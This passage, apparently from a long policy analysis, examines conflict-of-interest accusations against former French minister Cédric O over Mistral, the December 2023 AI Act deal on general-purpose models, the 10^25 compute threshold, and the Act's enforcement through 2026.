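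He also sat with Mensch on Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne's generative AI committee, which also included people from Meta and Google. On 20 December the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked how a former minister with shares in an AI company could sit on a body meant to inform public policy. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2023) records her charge that O and Mistral had used the committee to sway the government's position on the AI Act, which they wanted to weaken. She said this was known but offered no evidence.

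Barrot denied that any private interest had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to everyone concerned, guided only by the general interest, and that the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) was responsible for watching for conflicts of interest among former ministers. Morin-Desailly replied that O had never declared his Mistral investment to the HATVP, and that the authority had already warned him against joining Atos, a French IT group, "or any other technology company".

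### What the HATVP allowed and forbade

The HATVP rules on any paid company work that a former minister wants to take up within three years of leaving office. It first considers whether the job could lead to a criminal offence. A former minister breaks the law by working for, advising or investing in a company that he supervised, made contracts with or proposed decisions about in the previous three years. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. The HATVP then considers whether the job would compromise the independence of the officials he used to work with.

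In spring 2022, O asked to set up a consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved the plan on several conditions. He could not take a role or shares in any company he had dealt with as a minister in any of the ways specified in criminal law. Until 20 May 2025, he could not work for the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approach them on anyone's behalf. For three years after they stopped working together, he also could not approach ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former staff still in public jobs.

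The authority told him to be especially careful with digital companies and "suggested" that he consult it before taking one as a client or buying shares in one. Morin-Desailly overstated this as a warning against joining any technology company, and Corporate Europe Observatory overstated it as a ban on owning technology shares, which the text does not contain.

In *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), the HATVP refused to let O join the Atos board because it found a substantial risk of an offence. Atos had received state grants in 2021 for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services, and O's office had given its opinion on the funding and represented the economy ministry at meetings about it. Mistral did not exist until April 2023, so O could not have made any decision about it as a minister. By the HATVP's reasoning, his owning shares in Mistral was probably lawful.

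It is less certain whether O should have asked the HATVP first. He needed a new opinion for any new professional activity, but he could argue that Mistral was a client and investment of the consultancy that the HATVP had already approved. That argument is stronger for an outside adviser than for a co-founder. O did consult the authority that autumn about Artefact, a data and AI consultancy, and it gave its opinion on 7 November, in the week of the breakdown in Brussels (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023)). The HATVP seems not to have published an opinion on Mistral.

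The conditions mattered more for lobbying than for the shares. O could not lawfully approach Barrot's ministry about the AI Act, nor the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, or Borne, because both had been ministers alongside him. But the conditions did not mention the EU institutions, so he was free to speak for Mistral in Brussels. They did not name the president or his staff either. Because the French constitution separates the president from the government, the ban on approaching members of the government did not cover the president, who was O's most important contact.

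It was unclear whether O's seat on the AI committee was compatible with the limits on his lobbying. If Borne invited him, he had not approached her, but the seat let him advise her government on AI during months when he could not lobby her ministers on it.

The HATVP later opened a file on O, which it confirmed to Electron Libre in June 2024 (Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024)), but it has not announced a result. In September 2024 it approved his next company, which sells AI-based educational products, and kept the ban on lobbying his old ministries in place until 19 May 2025 (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024)).

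Later evidence suggests that Barrot was too confident in the authority. The Cour des comptes' *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), a report by the national audit court, described the authority's checks on such conditions as haphazard and sanctions as very rare. In February 2026 Latombe raised O's case, without naming him, with the authority's president, Jean Maïa. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its conditions, and said it had just adopted a plan to improve this (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026)).

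### Whether O changed France's position

France had changed its position. When it chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, with O as its digital minister until May, it backed some duties for general-purpose systems. That year O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. By mid-2023 he had helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a reversal.

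O told the committee of inquiry that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one bit), and offered to send quotations to prove it. He said he had always seen Europe's attitude to innovation as an enormous problem. But he said he was not against regulation, and he regretted that the EU was delaying some of the rules for high-risk uses, including rules on products for children that would apply to his new company. He objected to regulating models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of whether they were used to study clouds for the weather service or to recommend cat videos. He would have accepted heavy duties for companies with very large numbers of users.

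His 2022 remark fits this account, because the Act then mainly regulated uses of AI, but the French presidency's proposal fits less well. He also said that the provisions he opposed had entered the text in September 2023, but that can't be true of all of them. Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models in June, and that summer AI Business' *France* reported O's complaint that Parliament's version in effect prevented European models from emerging. He may have been thinking of the compute thresholds, which came up in the autumn.

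Nobody at the hearing asked whether he had lobbied the French government or kept to the HATVP's conditions, so his sworn testimony does not help settle the main accusation.

There is good evidence that Mistral had access to policymakers. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital policy department, just over two months after the company was founded. Macron also invited Mistral to dinner at the Élysée with another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and watched "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next. Polu was describing his own influence rather than Cédric O's, and he did not specify the announcement, which may have had nothing to do with the AI Act.

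The timeline is evidence against Morin-Desailly's version. Macron voiced doubts about the Act in June 2023, in answer to Mensch, and Barrot was criticising Parliament's text that summer. Borne did not set up the AI committee until September, so France's opposition to the rules cannot have started there. O could still have influenced France's position earlier, since he was advising Mistral by June. But Mensch could put his case to Macron directly, and the company needed O less than his critics assumed.

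Germany reached the same position without Cédric O. It had its own start-up to protect, and its ministers saw the rules as a threat to their plans for AI. France had the same reasons, plus a public investment in Mistral, and Parliament's version of the Act went much further than anything the French Council presidency had proposed in 2022. The French government would therefore probably have opposed that version even if O had stayed out of AI. He may have made the opposition firmer or given officials better arguments for it, but no public document shows that he changed a minister's mind.

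The conflict-of-interest complaint doesn't depend on settling this. French law defines a conflict of interest as a situation that influences, or appears to influence, someone's impartial exercise of a function. O advised the government on AI while owning part of an AI company, which was a good reason to keep him off the committee, whatever he said there.

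## The agreement of 8 December and what followed

The final trilogue began at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators worked through the night and stopped at 1pm on Thursday. In those 22 hours they settled the rules for foundation models, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The subject had nearly sunk the law in November but was one of the quicker ones to settle. On Friday the two sides were still looking for a compromise on which uses of AI to ban, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced a deal that night. His *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) put the length of the session at 37 hours.

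The deal had two tiers, like the scheme that France, Germany and Italy had rejected a month earlier. Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe thought Parliament's approach had prevailed over the three governments' codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the big technology companies had won a major victory, because the negotiators had deleted most of the duties Parliament wanted. Both were partly right, because the law would bind the company that makes the model, as Parliament wanted, but the duties for nearly every model then on the market were much lighter than in Parliament's June text.

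### The terms for general-purpose models

In its press release on the deal with the European Parliament, the Council described transparency duties for all foundation models and a stricter regime for "high-impact" ones, but gave no numerical threshold for the stricter regime. The final Act sets one and calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models".

*Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles, sets out four duties for every company that makes such a model. The company must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to regulators on request. It must tell application makers enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting the choice of authors who have opted out of having their work used. It must also publish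 a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Developers of open models get a partial exemption. A company that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence is exempt from the first two duties. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model reveals little about its data, as the release of Mistral 7B had shown.

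The exemption may also help a business less than a university. According to the Act's preamble, the exemption should not cover developers who make money from an open model, for instance by selling technical support or a related software platform. Mistral planned to give models away and sell services around them, so it is debatable how far the company could rely on the exemption.

Models with "systemic risk" carry a second set of duties. Under the part of Article 55 quoted in *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, their makers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the Commission's new AI Office. Parliament had wanted outsiders to test every foundation model, but Article 55 does not require outside testing. Open models with systemic risk are not exempt. According to the preamble, developers should tell the AI Office about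 them early because the measures the law requires may be harder to take once the weights have been released.

The preamble's examples of systemic risk resemble those discussed at the Bletchley summit. They include help with biological weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves and problems of human control. Mensch had therefore lost the argument about whether the law should address such risks in the model itself, even though the stricter rules did not yet affect any model he had released.

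The three governments' joint paper would have replaced the legal duties with codes. Codes remained, but in a smaller role. Until official technical standards exist, a company can follow an approved code of practice to show that it meets its duties. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

| | Rules for every model | Extra rules for the most capable | Enforcement |
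|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk reduction, documentation, independent testing | None: the same rules for all | Binding law |
| Joint paper, November 2023 | A model card | None | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first |
| Mensch, November 2023 | None | None | Rules on applications and harmful uses |
| Final Act | Documentation (with an exemption for open models), copyright policy, training summary | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

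### How high the threshold was

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The formula C ≈ 6ND, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, gives an idea of how much that is. Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest downloadable model in 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

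That is about a twelfth of the threshold. A model the size of Mistral 7B could hardly reach it at all. With 7.3 billion parameters, the number of tokens needed is

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 7.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.28 × 10¹⁴

or 228 trillion, about 160 times what Chinchilla used. A developer following the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would cross the line with a model of roughly 290 billion parameters, trained on 5.8 trillion tokens.

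Philipp Hacker, writing on Verfassungsblog five days after the deal, thought that only GPT-4 and perhaps Gemini and one or two other models were above the threshold. He considered the threshold far too high. In his view, models trained with around 10²⁴ operations, such as the original ChatGPT, already posed serious safety and security risks, and developers were steadily making smaller models more capable.

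The threshold protected Mistral's existing models but not the larger ones it hoped to build. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Mistral raised €385 million three days after the deal, so it could have paid for such a model several times over.

The formula also somewhat understates the computing that counts under the Act, since it covers only the main training run. The Act also includes later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. This could matter for Mistral, which makes many of its small models by distillation, using a large model to produce a smaller and cheaper one. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that the company did this on a massive scale.

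Compute is a crude measure, as Gopher and Chinchilla had shown, and the legislators allowed for errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users, the quality of its training data and how independently it can act. Cédric O's complaint that the rules ignore whether a model studies clouds or recommends cat videos looks weaker against the final text, because a model built only for weather would probably not count as general-purpose.

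The Commission can change the threshold, and according to the preamble it should do so as hardware and algorithms improve. It was still 10²⁵ in the version of 27 July 2026, shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

### The week after the deal

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B within days of the agreement, at first by posting only a download link on X, without explanation. The model combines eight sets of parameters, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed. Hacker used it as his example because it faced none of the stricter rules.

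On 11 December Mistral announced its €385 million funding round. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led it, and Salesforce, BNP Paribas and the shipping company CMA CGM joined, according to Le Monde's *France's unicorn start-up Mistral AI embodies its artificial intelligence hopes* (2023). The round valued the company at about €2 billion, eight times its June valuation. Mensch told the newspaper he wanted to create "a European champion with a global vocation", with an open and decentralised approach to the technology.

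He sounded just as confident in Le Figaro. When Mediavilla (2023) asked in *IA : ces champions européens qui s'imposent dans la course* whether the founders could have set up in California, he answered, "Nous nous sentons très bien à Paris, pourquoi partir aux États-Unis ?" (We feel very much at home in Paris, so why leave for the United States?). He said developers had downloaded Mistral 7B a million times and some companies had dropped ChatGPT for Mistral. He argued that open models made his customers "souverains" (sovereign).

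Breton defended the agreement as a "launchpad" for European start-ups and, according to Le Figaro, as "résolument pro-business" (resolutely pro-business). He also complained that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the legislators. His complaint is an odd account of the previous month, when the opposition that most threatened the Act had come from the French, German and Italian governments.

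Macron was unhappy with the agreement. On the day Mistral announced its funding round, he said it was not a good idea for Europe to regulate much more than everyone else. The round is some evidence against his view. Investors usually spend weeks negotiating a deal of that size, so they were probably preparing to put in hundreds of millions while Parliament's stricter version was still possible. But Mistral had an exceptional team and strong political backing, so its success is weak evidence of what investors would do for a less famous company.

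Lack of money was a bigger handicap for European AI companies than the Act. By the end of September 2023, investors had put about four and a half times as much into AI in the United States as in Europe, according to figures from the investment firm Atomico that Mediavilla cited. In mid-November the head of Aleph Alpha had described his company as in "existential danger" when discussing the sums going to OpenAI.

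Despite its objections, France did not veto the Act. The member states unanimously approved the detailed text on 2 February 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*).

### Microsoft and the closed model

On 26 February, less than four weeks later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large. Fortune (2024) noted that the model would not be open. Microsoft was investing €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers.

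The news angered people who had worked on the Act. Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many participants had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, as if Mistral were doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The Commission also said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

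The overlap in time does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Mensch had been raising them with Macron since June. Microsoft's €15 million was also less than 1% of Mistral's December valuation, too little to buy control. But critics could fairly say that legislators should have known about the talks. They were weighing the arguments of a European challenger to the American giants, and its planned partnership with one of those giants was relevant to their assessment.

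The partnership was also awkward for the French government, which had defended Mistral partly in the name of independence. Mensch told the French Senate in May 2024 that Mistral kept its independence by selling through several cloud companies, which were "both competitors and partners", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*. The partnership made commercial sense because many large companies avoid buying from an unfamiliar supplier because of the paperwork, but can easily add a product from a cloud service they already use. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that offering Mistral Large on Microsoft's service brought in about 1,000 customers almost immediately (Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*).

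Closing Mistral Large is harder to reconcile with the company's claim since September that open release was a safeguard against an oligopoly. Mistral kept its best model closed once it had one worth selling. A closed model also gets no open-source exemption, so its maker owes all four basic duties. Goldman reported that by March 2025 Mensch was advertising a renewed focus on open models, this time to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Mistral's openness has depended a good deal on who its strongest competitor is.

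### Mensch's later verdicts

Mensch accepted early on that Mistral could manage the finished Act, but he said it should not force him to disclose business secrets. That concern bears most directly on the training summary, which Mistral must provide even for its open models. Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis also found the final version "fine" after "significant improvements on the finish line".

The preamble partly addresses his concern. A company can list its main data collections and describe the rest in prose, without technical detail. This protects Mistral's methods for choosing and cleaning text, which are probably its real secrets. An author may learn very little from such a summary about whether the company used a particular book.

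In the 2024 podcast where he called compute thresholds ill-directed, Mensch also explained that the rules were bearable because Mistral already evaluated and documented its models, according to TubeGraph's summary. This undercuts the idea that the duties were a serious burden. It also supports his complaint that they would do little to make products safer, because the law would mainly affect careless developers if good ones were already doing this work.

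By March 2025 Mensch said the regulation was "in a workable state". *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that he still found the Act premature and too focused on technology. But he no longer thought regulation was Europe's biggest problem, and worried more about its fragmented market and whether its companies were ambitious enough in using AI.

The code of practice followed that July. On 18 July, the Commission published guidelines on who had to comply, and the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral signed the code, which was voluntary but was the simplest way to show compliance with the mandatory duties.

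At the National Assembly in May 2026 Mensch was more critical again. He called compliance "jouable" (doable) for Mistral, but "pénible" (a pain). He objected that data protection, copyright and AI rules covered much the same material in slightly different terms, and that each of the 27 countries had a separate authority. The main burden he described, however, came from national company, tax and employment laws, not AI rules. Because these laws differed by country, he had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to operate in about ten European countries.

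His warning about new founders also applies less to the Act's model rules than he implied. Most AI start-ups build applications on other companies' models, so those rules do not cover them. A small company that publishes a free, open model below the threshold needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The heavier requirements for a typical start-up are those on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs. These requirements put the burden on applications, as Mensch had wanted in 2023.

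He told the deputies that new rules favour big American companies because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels. That is generally plausible, but the AI Act is a poor example. In autumn 2023 the French president supported Mistral, which had 22 employees, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of Microsoft and Google, thought that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made the decisive difference.

### The law in December 2026

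All four basic duties now apply to new general-purpose models, as do the extra duties for models with systemic risk. For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

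The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent model makers formal requests for information. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)) and covered security and copyright. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients when she spoke to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), so it is not known whether Mistral was among them.

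In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, from three civil-society groups backed by two members of the European Parliament. The signatories urged the leaders to ensure the rules were fully enforced, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market as possible next steps after the information requests. They pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, including how much compute they used, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

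It will struggle to do so with its present staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The rules on uses are taking longer to come into force. Bans on the most harmful practices already apply, and chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. But legislators have postponed the requirements for high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Mensch had wanted the EU to regulate applications, not models. For at least another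 year, however, companies that train general-purpose models will have legal duties under the Act, while most of the duties on companies that sell high-risk tools, such as those for grading exams, will not yet apply.
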